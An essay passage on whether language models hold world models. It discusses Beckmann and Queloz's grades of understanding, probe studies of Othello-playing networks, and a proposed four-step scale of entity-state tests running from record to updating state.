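Beckmann and Queloz are more permissive. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three grades:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects different things as they are in fact connected. It is static if the connections stay as training left them, as with Marie Curie and physics, and dynamic if the model updates them as it reads.
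- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Their main example is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and later developed a circuit that treats the numbers as rotations around a circle, which also gave the right answers for new examples.

On this scale, an entity state is enough for static state-of-the-world understanding, which only requires the model to connect an entity with its attributes. A table with a row linking Marie Curie to physics also meets that requirement. The table falls short of the conceptual grade because it doesn't match new descriptions of Curie to her row. Neither grade requires an entity's attributes to constrain each other.

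Beckmann and Queloz's example of the dynamic grade is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The network learned only from lists of moves. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recounts that linear probes could read the contents of each square with 99.5 percent accuracy, and that changing this internal board changed the network's moves to match. Other researchers then found neurons that apply narrow rules, for example that square B4 is empty if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. Some of these rules contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. So the same network can contain both a board state and a collection of local rules that fill it in. The consistency of that board depends on the training games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on random legal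 games did well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed at once when they forced it off its chosen moves. Beckmann and Queloz regard the championship network as more integrated because squares all over the board influence its moves, but its failures suggest that wide influence doesn't guarantee a consistent board.

Beckmann also uses the philosophical distinction between occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, and dispositional beliefs, which a person holds without thinking of them. By analogy, a language model's weights always hold the connection between Michael Jordan and basketball, while the vector at "Jordan" represents basketball only when the model reads the name. The database objection applies most directly to the weights. The model retrieves the entity state from them, and the question is what it can do with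 that state.

Beckmann also suggests a way to test whether a layer is retrieving stored information or combining its inputs into something new. For each output feature, one divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of all incoming weights, ignoring signs. If one input has a weight of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests retrieval. Four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination. Nobody has tested the proposal, and researchers would first have to identify the features. The ratio also could not identify a coherent state, because a layer that infers Europe from France through a single weight would have the same ratio as one that retrieves France from Paris.

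### Four steps from a record to a state that updates

These standards differ mainly in how much they require of a world model, so naming the steps between a list of facts and a model that can be run forward is more useful than choosing one standard. Each step has its own test, which some kind of conventional software can pass.

| Term | What it requires | Test that marks the step | Software that passes |
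|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The model can retrieve an attribute of the entity | Ask for the attribute in several wordings | A list of questions and answers |
| Shared state | Different computations read the attribute from the same representation | Change the attribute there; different tasks that use it should all follow, and unrelated answers should stay | A table with one row per city |
| Coherent state | The entity's attributes constrain one another | Change one attribute; those it determines should change too, and the others should stay | Linked tables of cities and countries |
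| State that updates | Events change the representation as they would change the entity | Describe an event; the model should then continue as if the result had been true from the start | A video game that tracks its characters |

A test for a shared state should use tasks that differ in more than wording. For example, naming the country Paris is in and naming that country's head of government both depend on the country but have different answers. The test is stronger if it includes a task that the model learns only afterwards, as in the inductive bias probe.

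The choice of attributes matters more when testing for a coherent state. Currency is a better choice than language because it normally follows from the country. The test should also include an attribute that often goes with the country but doesn't follow from it, such as the style of the city's old buildings. If the building style changes too, the model may be following correlations.

A model can reach a later step without reaching an earlier one. It may maintain an updated state of a beaker's contents through a story and still give contradictory answers about a city after an edit to one of the city's facts. The terms therefore describe how a model handles a particular kind of fact and can't be used to rank the model as a whole.
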